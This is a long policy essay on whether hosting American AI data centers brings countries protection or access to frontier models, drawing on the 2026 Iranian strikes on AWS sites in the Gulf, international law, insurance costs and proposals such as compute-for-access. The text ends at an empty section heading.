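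*Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with bases. It argues that American-backed data centers in the Gulf extend Washington's influence, because the United States controls the chips and can demand safeguards on the models and users. Its account of who holds the inputs is persuasive, but its claim that such infrastructure is harder to dislodge than a military base is less convincing, since a host can cut a data center's power in minutes.

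Pine Gap, the joint satellite intelligence base in central Australia, depends on an unusually close alliance. Australia and the United States had shared intelligence for years before they built it, and both wanted what the satellites could collect. An American AI company has no such reason to share its secrets with a host government, particularly one that the US government doesn't fully trust.

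## Does hosting AI compute deter attack or make a country a target?

Many governments accept American bases mainly because they expect the United States to defend them in return. Some people expected American data centers to bring similar protection. According to Just Security, the Gulf's 2025 AI deals led to speculation that their real aim was to secure Washington's military support even in a future without oil. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, which is some evidence against that expectation.

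### Data centers as tripwires

The argument that hosting AI compute deters attack comes from military strategy. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the small American garrison in West Berlin could deter the Soviet army because killing its soldiers would guarantee an American response. Strategists call such a force a tripwire.

A large American data center could conceivably have a similar effect. An attacker would have to worry about retaliation, the Pentagon would have a reason to put air defenses nearby, and Washington would lose more by abandoning the host.

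But destroying servers would probably anger American voters less than killing soldiers, and Emiratis would probably bear much of the loss at Stargate UAE. Even troops may not deter an attack. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small deployments often fail because the attacker may win before reinforcements arrive and the soldiers' deaths don't force a president to fight.

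Oil facilities are probably a closer comparison than troops. In September 2019, drones and missiles briefly knocked out about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The United States blamed Iran but didn't bomb it. The US sent more troops and air defense systems to Saudi Arabia, so the value of the oil brought the country some extra protection, but only after the attack.

### Taiwan's chip factories

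People who think technology can protect a country usually point to Taiwan. The journalist Craig Addison popularized the idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. China needs Taiwanese chips, so an invasion would damage its own economy. The United States needs them too, so it has a strong reason to defend the island.

The main criticism is that Beijing may not decide on economic grounds. Its claim to Taiwan is decades older than the chip industry, and Chinese leaders treat it as a matter of sovereignty. China also did not invade in the nearly four decades before TSMC existed, so chips can't fully explain the peace. And Washington has responded to its dependence on Taiwanese chips partly by getting TSMC to build factories in Arizona, which gradually weakens its reason to defend the ones in Taiwan.

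Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, draws a different lesson from Taiwan, which is that fifty years of Chinese threats didn't drive investors away. That is encouraging for Gulf governments that want to keep building, but it offers little evidence about whether factories prevent a war.

Taiwan's chip industry is thought to deter a Chinese attack partly because China itself depends on the chips. A hosted cluster lacks that protection. Iran didn't depend on Amazon's servers in Bahrain, so it lost almost nothing by attacking them.

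### Easy to find and easy to stop

A large data center is hard to hide, and much of its equipment stands outside. Its fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

Air defenses help, but a data center needs them to work nearly every time. Soliman reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones during the war by May 6. About 7 percent of the missiles and 5 percent of the drones got through. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present".

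That seems too optimistic for a single site. If each drone has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker needs 14 drones for a slightly better than even chance of at least one hit, and 45 for a 90 percent chance. Iran launched more than 100 times that many in about ten weeks. One hit wouldn't necessarily stop a large campus with spare cooling, but the attacker can try again the next night. Brookings also doubts that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defenses would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

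Military customers give an enemy a stronger reason to attack a data center. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the same data centers handle military and civilian work. A ministry that stores its records on an American cloud may therefore be keeping them in the same building as US military data without knowing it.

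### Sabotage between AI rivals

Countries competing to build the best AI might also attack data centers to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project that came close, because it would fear permanent domination. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

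In their account, sabotage would probably begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could escalate to physical attacks on power plants or data centers. They suggest building the most important data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

If they are right, a country that hosts frontier training faces a danger that a country hosting only inference mostly avoids. It could even be a more tempting target than Texas, because bombing an American cluster in a third country is less likely to start a nuclear war than bombing the United States.

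The forecaster Peter Wildeford disagrees in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). He argues that governments can recognize a nuclear attack, but can't easily tell how close a foreign lab is to superintelligence, agree on what would justify sabotage, or know whether sabotage would stop the project. The last objection is a good one, because a lab with a copy of its model can resume training elsewhere. But poor information doesn't necessarily make a host safer, since a government that can't tell how far its rival has got might attack too early.

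Iran's strikes weren't sabotage of this kind, because Iran isn't competing to build superintelligence and it hit regional cloud sites during a war that had already begun.

### The attacks on Amazon

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and another drone struck near a third in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting.

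Customers noticed the disruption immediately. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) mentions problems at the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay and intermittent failures in mobile and phone banking at Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. Careem, the region's leading taxi and delivery platform, fully restored its services within 48 hours.

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, separate groups of data centers that are supposed to cover for one another. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Reuters then reported a new disruption in Bahrain after drone activity on March 23, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline.

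After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again. Iran said it had destroyed the company's central data hub there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Egypt Independent reports that satellite images showed extensive damage.

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, often using backups. AWS was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

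The attacks also provide limited evidence against the indispensability claim. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts AWS's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $42.2 billion, a record pace, even though the Bahrain region was offline and the UAE region was badly damaged. The two regions were probably a small part of Amazon's business, and a huge AI cluster would be harder to replace. But so far, the banks and their customers in the Gulf seem to have suffered more than Amazon.

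### Why Iran chose data centers

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

The US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. News organizations have reported that the military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. But it isn't clear that any of this work ran in the Gulf, and a researcher writing for Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may simply have wanted to punish the UAE for its American ties. RUSI adds that Iran probably also wanted to make defenders use up scarce air defense missiles and to impose economic costs.

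Iran had changed its explanation by July. It now described the cruise missile attack as a response to American strikes on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, the site of an Iranian nuclear power project (Williams, 2026, *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*). On that reasoning, a data center is a target because it is valuable, whether or not the military uses it.

Iran also threatened sites it hadn't hit. The Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed it on a map, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, The Straits Times reports. Iran doesn't seem to have carried out this threat. In this case an outside enemy threatened the cluster, rather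 than the host as in the hostage claim, and the host had to pay for the defenses.

### The data centers or the bases?

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the data centers were targeted because Gulf states chose American AI over Chinese and Washington used the same commercial technology for its military operations. It notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on the Guards' target list, and says the company was listed because it chose the American side.

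That may well explain why G42 was on the list, but not why Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain. Iran was firing at neighbors that hosted American forces. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and US forces use Al Dhafra air base in the UAE. About 400 missiles and drones had got through by May 6, and only a handful hit Amazon's sites. Iran would almost certainly have attacked both countries even if they had hosted no American servers.

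Hosting affected which buildings Iran aimed at and how far the damage spread. A strike on a data center, unlike one on an empty warehouse, can stop people in another city from using their bank.

### What did Washington do?

Any American response to the attacks on Amazon is hard to identify because the United States was already bombing Iran. It launched new strikes on the night of July 20, around the time of the cruise missile attack in Bahrain, but said they were meant to reduce Iran's ability to attack merchant ships.

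In March, Emily Harding of the think tank CSIS called for the US military to protect American technology companies' sites worldwide, according to IMI (2026), a German research group critical of the military. Two months later, Soliman wrote that it was still unclear how the Gulf states and their American partners would defend data centers. The July export rule made it easier for the UAE to buy chips and weapons, which may help it defend itself, but the rule didn't commit the United States to defending the country.

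American forces also attacked data centers. DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026) reports that both sides struck commercial sites, including some in Iran. The United States would now find it awkward to argue that an enemy must not attack such sites.

### What the law allows

Soliman describes a data center that trains battlefield AI as neither purely civilian nor unambiguously military. International law has no such middle category, however. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may strike an object only if it meets two conditions:

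- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

A data center that runs an army's targeting software can meet both conditions even if banks use most of its servers, but a data center does not meet them just because its owner has Pentagon contracts for work done elsewhere.

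Even when a site is a lawful target, the attacker must take feasible precautions and hold back if it expects civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how to count the loss of civilian data. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data isn't an "object" in the legal sense, so its loss might not count as civilian harm in itself.

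Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but these basic rules are widely accepted as customary law that binds every state. Iran's March justification could be valid only if the Amazon sites were being used for military work. Its July explanation is much weaker, because damage to Iranian civilian sites doesn't make a data center in Bahrain a military target.

A host can reduce the legal risk by requiring operators to keep military work out of commercial sites. But it usually can't see what runs on a foreign company's servers, so it may struggle to convince an enemy that a site is civilian. Australia insists on knowing what happens at Pine Gap, and a country that hosts a large cluster would have good reason to ask for the same.

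### The price of building in a war zone

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. The same coverage would have cost about $260,000 before the war. They also use their financial model to show how the war might affect a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE:

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
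| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital costs | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE returns compared with the United States | About 1.7% lower | About 7.8% lower |

For an American site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, those gaps come to about $170 million and $780 million. In the model, the UAE ranks first of ten countries without the war and sixth in the long-war scenario. The renewed fighting in July makes the long-war figures look more relevant.

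Both scenarios may underestimate the cost of war insurance. The Straits Times puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, less than Epoch AI's estimate. Full war coverage for a site of that value would cost about $1.5 billion at the quoted price, compared with about $300 million a year at the long-war rate. Insurers may have cut their prices since then, and an owner might insure only part of the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their estimates highly uncertain.

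Protecting the buildings costs money too. Emirati officials are considering putting some facilities underground and building those that hold the most sensitive data inside mountains. Other likely measures include interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* reports that nuclear-hardened bunkers in the United States cost more than $2,000 per square foot.

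Spreading the campus across the country would make it harder to destroy but less suitable for very large training runs. Companies can also protect themselves by preparing to move work to other countries. ASPI's *Cloud to ground* compares the big cloud companies' global networks to a military network built to survive attack. This protection reduces the host's leverage, because an operator that can keep running if Iran destroys a site in the UAE can also keep running if the UAE shuts one down.

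The war hasn't driven investors out. Brookfield, an investment company, says its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund will go ahead, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington says his country is "doubling down" on American technology. But in September, OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for the fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus it was expected to take, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The war may not be the reason.

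### What one war can show

The attacks prove that American data centers don't always protect a host, but the data centers may have deterred other attacks without anyone seeing it. Iran may have left Stargate UAE alone because it feared the American reaction, because the site had good air defenses, or because a half-built data center wasn't worth the missiles.

Iran was also a poor test of deterrence. The United States was already bombing it, so hitting Amazon's facilities added little to the punishment it could expect. A government at peace with Washington would risk far more by doing the same. And the Gulf had little AI compute to protect in early 2026. A finished 5-gigawatt campus might get more attention from the Pentagon.

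Hosts should worry more about how the war started. American companies had announced tens of billions of dollars of projects within easy range of Iran, and the US government went to war anyway. If those projects didn't make Washington more careful about the Gulf's safety, expecting them to bring a security guarantee seems optimistic.

The United States is already bound by treaty to help defend Norway, Japan and Canada, so a data center would add little to their protection. The dangers it might bring differ by country.

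Norway borders Russia, but an open attack on it would risk war with all of NATO, so sabotage is more likely. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers for opening a valve at a dam in Bremanger in April 2025, which released water for about four hours. A data center's cooling and power supply could be sabotaged in a similar way, and NATO members might struggle to agree on a response to such a small attack.

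Japan's position is more like the UAE's. It hosts around 55,000 American troops within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles, and in a war over Taiwan, China would have reason to attack those troops' bases with or without data centers nearby. Clusters used by the US military would give China more targets. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that new data center hubs could change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

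Canada is much farther from any likely attacker, and it shares air defense with the United States through NORAD, a joint command. A data center in Alberta would face mostly the same cyberattacks and sabotage as one in Texas. That makes Canada a safe place to put a frontier training cluster, but a lab that could build just as safely in Texas has little reason to give Canada much in return.

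## Can a host trade data center capacity for guaranteed access to frontier models?

American data centers didn't bring the Gulf states reliable military protection, but a host could ask AI labs for access to their models, which the labs can provide themselves. Leicht calls this bargain "compute-for-access". A country offers a lab somewhere to build quickly, and the lab promises access parity, so the country's customers get the same models at the same time as American customers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he suggests that a gigawatt of capacity built within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal.

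The host could also offer cheap electricity, according to Leicht's essay *Cut Off* (May 2026). In an earlier essay, Leicht describes the contract as a framework agreement backed by the host's government. It would cover the government's own AI purchases and set terms for local companies that buy from the lab.

### Why a country might want a guarantee

Leicht expects access to the best models to become scarcer. Supplying another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but a lab needs chips to serve each new user, and it could use those chips for someone else. So a country can't rely on being a large market to get good service. Labs also limit access to prevent misuse and to stop rivals from training cheaper models on the answers a lab's model gives (distillation). Leicht worries that Washington will add its own restrictions, perhaps by giving American companies first claim on the output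 of American models.

He says an importer faces three risks: the supplier can raise prices, deliver less during a shortage, or cut the country off. Access parity mainly protects against the last. A company in Seoul could get a new model on the same day as one in Chicago and still reach its usage limit within hours. A useful contract would therefore have to specify how much computing time the host's customers get and how the lab may change its prices.

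### How the lab becomes a lobbyist

Leicht expects a lab to lobby, rather than defy, the US government on the host's behalf. Once the lab has promised parity in writing and depends on the host's data center, a US order against that country would force the lab to break a contract and perhaps lose the site. The lab and its chip supplier would then have a reason to ask Washington for an exemption.

The labs want the capacity. Santos (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for sites of just 20 to 30 megawatts to get more inference capacity quickly. This is encouraging for small hosts, but a lab willing to use sites this small also has many places to choose from.

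The promise alone might not give the lab much reason to lobby. If AI output is scarce and Washington bars the lab from serving British customers, the lab can sell the same computing time to Americans. It would lose a lot only if Britain responded by shutting down the data center. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* proposes this penalty for a lab that breaks its contract.

That penalty could make lobbying well worth the lab's money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a full gigawatt site would bring in nearly $24 billion a year. If the lab would otherwise lose that much, raising the chance of an exemption by 10 percentage points is worth about $2.4 billion a year, far more than any lab spends on lobbyists.

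Trading compute for access relies on a mild version of the hostage claim, and it works best when the American company owns the chips. If a local company owns them, as G42 probably will at Stargate UAE, the host would punish its own investor by carrying out its threat.

### Can the likely hosts build fast enough?

Leicht says labs can realistically expect to build a big data center in 18 to 24 months, and that they won't diversify abroad if it takes four years. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, the UAE meets the 18-to-24-month timeline, but Britain, South Korea and Germany need about three years or more, even for a site a tenth the size of the one Leicht has in mind. The allies that might want this bargain most would first have to learn to build much faster.

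Grimm is more hopeful about Europe in *Building liberal compute*. He notes that Germany planned and built its first liquefied natural gas terminal in 10 months, and that Tesla's factory near Berlin took two and a half years. But the terminal was a response to an emergency, and a project that took as long as the factory would miss Leicht's deadline.

Electricity prices are probably a smaller obstacle than delay. Grimm puts them at $90 per megawatt-hour in Europe and $48 in the United States. Running a gigawatt around the clock would cost about $370 million more a year at the European price than at the American one, or 1.5 percent of the site's revenue when new. A year's delay costs about $5.5 billion in the Phillips-Robins model. A government trying to attract a lab should probably spend money on grid connections and permits before it subsidizes power.

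### Why supporters think labs would agree

Grimm argues that the US government would find it harder to cut Europe off if several American AI companies ran their inference there. He also thinks that after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a lab might want European compute as an "escape valve" that it could keep using if its own government turned against it, though he considers this scenario unlikely. To use it, the lab would also have to resist orders that Washington can enforce against its American headquarters, staff and bank accounts, so the compute is more useful as leverage in negotiations than as a way to keep operating.

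Other supporters see data centers as part of a larger bargain. A middle power could use so much American AI that losing its business would hurt the labs, or buy shares in the labs once they go public and ask for access guarantees in return. If labs compete on price, most of the gains from AI may go to the businesses that combine it with factories, expertise and customers. Many of those businesses are outside the United States, so a country with reliable access could stay prosperous without a frontier lab.

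Heavy use of American AI also makes a cut-off more harmful to the country. Shares in an AI lab carry less of this risk, but a minority shareholder can't make the lab disobey the US government.

### Britain's deal with Washington

Leicht prefers contracts with labs because the US government can reopen a technology deal over any disagreement, even one unrelated to technology. His main example is the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed in September 2025 during President Trump's state visit. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the deal as an informal memorandum on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI. Alongside it, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies announced £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure.

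The memorandum made the deal depend on "substantive progress" in a separate trade agreement, according to ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. Washington could therefore easily bring in other complaints, and it suspended the deal in December 2025. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) attributes the decision to concerns about British digital regulation and food standards. American officials also disliked Britain's 2 percent tax on the revenue of large technology companies, which raises around £800 million a year.

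Talks resumed in February 2026, at first mainly about civil nuclear power and fusion, as Miller (2026) reported in *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume*. By late October the deal was only partly restored. The two sides still disagreed about the digital tax and online safety rules, and the US was threatening 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes.

The promised investment doesn't seem to have given Britain the upper hand. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats were assuring Trump officials that he wouldn't target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

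### OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK

Leicht's preference for labs looks less safe given Stargate UK. OpenAI paused the project without any order from Washington, and it is still on hold. Leicht says the company cited copyright rules and energy prices.

OpenAI's reasons are believable, but a lab seeking better terms could give the same ones. Leicht recommends that countries relax copyright rules for labs that expand there. The British government could do that, but British musicians and publishers would bear some of the cost, and OpenAI could still build its next cluster in Texas.

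A binding contract might have made the pause more expensive. But the lab would want something in return for signing one, and the host would need to make its own promises about power and planning permission.

Britain is still only a partial test of whether a host can trade compute for model access, because Stargate UK's planned chips would probably use less than a tenth of a gigawatt and nobody has shown that its terms included equal access to frontier models. But the case shows that a host can lose a project for ordinary commercial reasons before it has any compute to bargain with.

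### Has any host obtained the promise?

Leicht says the UAE was in no position to ask for parity in 2025, because persuading Washington to let it have the chips was already difficult. He thinks Stargate Norway had the beginnings of such a bargain, but the two sides negotiated it before guaranteed access became urgent. Grimm lists the Norwegian site at 520 megawatts, about half of Leicht's gigawatt. OpenAI has since withdrawn from part of the project, which Leicht now describes as a Microsoft data center.

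Governments and labs have made more agreements since June 2026, including OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi, but none is publicly known to exchange compute for access parity. Anthropic's October agreement with Singapore covers safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). A private contract could contain an unannounced guarantee, though a government that had won one would have good reason to tell its voters.

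The UAE may have a better chance now that it has easier access to chips. If OpenAI still hasn't signed its lease on the Abu Dhabi campus, the government could ask for parity as a condition.

### Would the promise survive an order from Washington?

A lab would almost certainly obey a US order to restrict the host's access, even if it had promised parity. Commercial contracts often excuse a company that can't perform because of a government order, and a host would struggle to get a lab to sign one without such a clause. If the host responded to the order by cutting the data center's power, it would punish the company it needed to lobby for it, and the lab still couldn't legally restore the service. The host's threat is more useful before the order is issued, when the lab can still argue against it.

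The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest thing to a test. Tom Reed, interviewing Leicht, cited a *Wired* report that the order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials linked to China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed the model. If these accounts are right, foreign access helped cause the restriction, and a lab with many foreign commitments could attract more scrutiny.

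Allies had little success in asking for exceptions. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Brussels then had to take the matter up with the White House. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. The British government denied having asked for one, according to Miller's *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (2026).

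These refusals don't settle whether lobbying by a lab would work, because neither Britain nor the EU had a gigawatt site that Anthropic was afraid of losing. Anthropic was also a poor advocate, because it was in a legal battle with the Pentagon at the time. Leicht says a host would ideally also have the support of labs with better standing in Washington.

### Leicht's answer on the June order

Leicht calls the Fable episode a "red herring". Americans lost the model too, so a contract guaranteeing British customers the same access as American ones would not have been breached.

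This is true of what happened, but Washington had ordered a cutoff only for foreign nationals. A lab that could check its customers' nationality would have kept serving Americans, and labs now have a good reason to develop such checks.

He also argues that the government can't be very worried about a model it lets every American company use, so it would have little reason to keep it from allies. The June order is a counterexample because, on paper, it left Fable 5 available to any American while barring the citizens of every ally.

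Events soon after the interview, which Reed recorded on June 19, gave his argument mixed support. A week later, Washington let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, but only American firms were among the first to get it (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Fable 5 became available again to Americans and foreigners at the same time. Commercial parity therefore held for Fable, but it would not have helped anyone abroad who wanted Mythos.

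A parity contract would probably be most useful against milder discrimination, such as a lab launching products in the United States first because it is short of chips. The lab controls launch order, so the host could change its decision by threatening to stop the data center.

### Restricted models and government use

Leicht accepts that his basic bargain covers only models on the open market. The table lists what he thinks a host would need for each kind of access, with a judgement of how much hosting would help.

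| Kind of access | What the host needs | How much hosting helps |
|---|---|---|
| Models on general sale | A lab that wants its compute | Quite a lot, unless Washington intervenes |
| Restricted releases, such as Mythos 5 | Companies that pass US security checks, including on ties to China | A little |
| Government and military use | Secure agencies and US approval | Very little |

For restricted models, Leicht thinks the host's compute might still persuade someone involved in the decision to suggest an exception for a trusted ally, but that getting one depends mostly on security cooperation. A lab can't promise a host much access to these models anyway. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

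This limits the value of commercial parity, because Leicht himself expects new models to go to US security agencies and selected companies first. Suppose a lab releases a better model every six months and restricts each one for the first three months. A host with perfect commercial parity would be one model behind the selected companies half the time. That delay could matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against hackers, but hardly at all to a firm that uses AI to write invoices.

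Britain is also seeking government cooperation more directly, through a defense AI partnership with the United States that Burnham announced in September 2026 (Koopman 2026, *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*). If the partnership leads to better access to frontier models, the reason is more likely to be Britain's long military relationship with Washington than its data centers.

### Using the allies' supply chains

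A host can ask for more if it has a good alternative to the deal. Several middle powers hold assets that would be much harder for the United States to replace than a data center. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-printing machines, South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment. Together they could make continued supply depend on access to chips and models, and Leicht suggests that in an extreme case they could threaten to sell some of these products to China.

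That threat would be far stronger than switching off a gigawatt, but also more dangerous for the countries that make it. The United States could respond with tariffs or withhold intelligence from countries that depend on it for defense. Washington is already trying to stop its partners from hedging. According to Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026), the State Department drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they couldn't join both its Pax Silica group and a competing Chinese framework.

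Europe has so far cooperated without securing access first. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in June while the White House was still restricting their use of frontier models, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out.

Even a successful bargain over chips might not last if the United States later needed its allies less. Some supporters of a harder line want the allies to demand kill switches on American data centers, to use if Washington broke its word, but it is hard to imagine any US government agreeing.

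Chatham House describes the opposite strategy, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. The country would avoid a confrontation but give up its best means of enforcing the guarantee.

### Could a country lure a whole lab?

Leicht thinks it was never realistic for Anthropic to relocate to Europe, as some Europeans hoped it would when the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company in early 2026. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at one American project, while the EU's entire public supercomputing network had roughly 57,000 AI chips. If Anthropic left, the US government could also restrict its access to the American chips. The company was preparing to sell shares on the American stock market, where it could raise far more money than in London or Paris.

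He recommends a gradual approach. Allied governments could buy more from a lab, offer it lower taxes and help it raise money from pension funds, so that more of its staff and computing moved abroad over time. Each step would give the host slightly more leverage to hold the lab to its promises. A public offer to take in the whole company would mostly give the administration an excuse to call the lab disloyal.

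### A joint frontier model

The most ambitious alternative is for allies to build a frontier model themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that mid-sized economies can't overcome the American lead individually and proposes a partnership. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) estimates that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

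More than half of that, $275 billion to $300 billion, would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and put them in data centers drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. About $25 billion more would buy up roughly half of the existing AI companies in the member countries. Leicht would structure the project like a private lab and have governments deal with it through senior "czars" who understand the technology. He stresses that his figures are rough.

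The coalition could probably afford the $125 billion a year, which is a lot for treasuries but less than a fifth of what five American technology companies expect to invest in 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the companies' investment at more than $700 billion and doubts that any group of middle powers could match it. Leicht answers that a research project could manage with much less because it wouldn't need to serve billions of users.

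Keeping the coalition together might be harder than paying for it. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea still expect more from their relationships with Washington. The United States could also tempt members away with data centers and exemptions from export controls, so an offer to host American compute could help break up the coalition. Leicht suggests members pay most of their share in advance so that they can't withdraw the money later.

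The project would also need American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents. Leicht hopes Washington wouldn't take it seriously enough to block access to either until it was too late. That is a weak basis for a $500 billion investment, and he doesn't expect the project to happen.

A cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the frontier wouldn't resolve his worry that even a short American lead could compound, but it could still be a useful backup for ordinary public services. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but warns that such a high standard could become an argument for doing nothing.

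Leicht still prefers compute-for-access, and says he would switch to the joint model if Washington blocked such deals or stopped sending chips to allied data centers. But a coalition that waited until then would start just as its chip supply was cut, and he thinks even a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price.

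## Does hosting build national AI capability or deepen dependence?

A country with guaranteed access to American models can use AI without being able to build or run its own. Governments that host data centers often hope to gain the ability to do so too. Norway's digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, laid the foundation stone of a large site near Narvik, in the Arctic. She said having data centers on Norwegian soil lets the country produce critical digital services at home, according to UiT, the Arctic University of Norway. Whether she is right depends on what the country wants to run and who gets to use the chips.

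### What a country might want compute for

Leicht describes four levels of computing capacity that a country might aim for. The lowest is enough for specialised inference, meaning the few AI services a country has good reason to run at home, such as those that process confidential records, help manage a power grid, or need answers faster than a distant server can respond. A government would first have to estimate how much of this work it has, then build sites that are protected against espionage and sabotage.

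A more ambitious country might want to run all its domestic inference in local data centers. These are expensive to run in many advanced economies, so Leicht expects the government would have to subsidise local computing or require companies to use it. The country would also have to keep importing chips and probably models. He therefore thinks this would make the country only a little more independent.

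Narrow training produces specialised models that a country wants to control completely, such as a military system or a model trained on a manufacturer's confidential data. This training may need only a small number of the newest chips, but it also needs engineers who understand the data and owners who will share it.

Frontier training needs a huge cluster and some of the world's best researchers. In 2025 Leicht thought xAI was perhaps the only latecomer that had caught up, although others had spent heavily.

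The last column of the table is a judgement of how much a foreign-run cluster would help.

| Goal | Needs besides chips | What a foreign-run cluster adds |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised inference | An estimate of demand, strong security | Nearby machines, which the host may not control |
| All domestic inference | Subsidies or rules, a steady supply of models | A lot of capacity, if local users can rent it |
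| Narrow training | Private data, specialised engineers | Useful computing time, if the host has reserved some |
| Frontier training | Top researchers, vast funding | Very little |

Leicht complained in 2025 that most middle powers weren't aiming at any of these levels. They typically planned projects of 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years, with few provisions for security and no serious estimates of demand. He also warned that chip rental prices were volatile and sometimes low. The 2026 shortage has made tenants easier to find, so that warning now looks weaker. But a foreign tenant that fills the whole site doesn't bring the host closer to any of the four goals.

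### What happened to Stargate Norway

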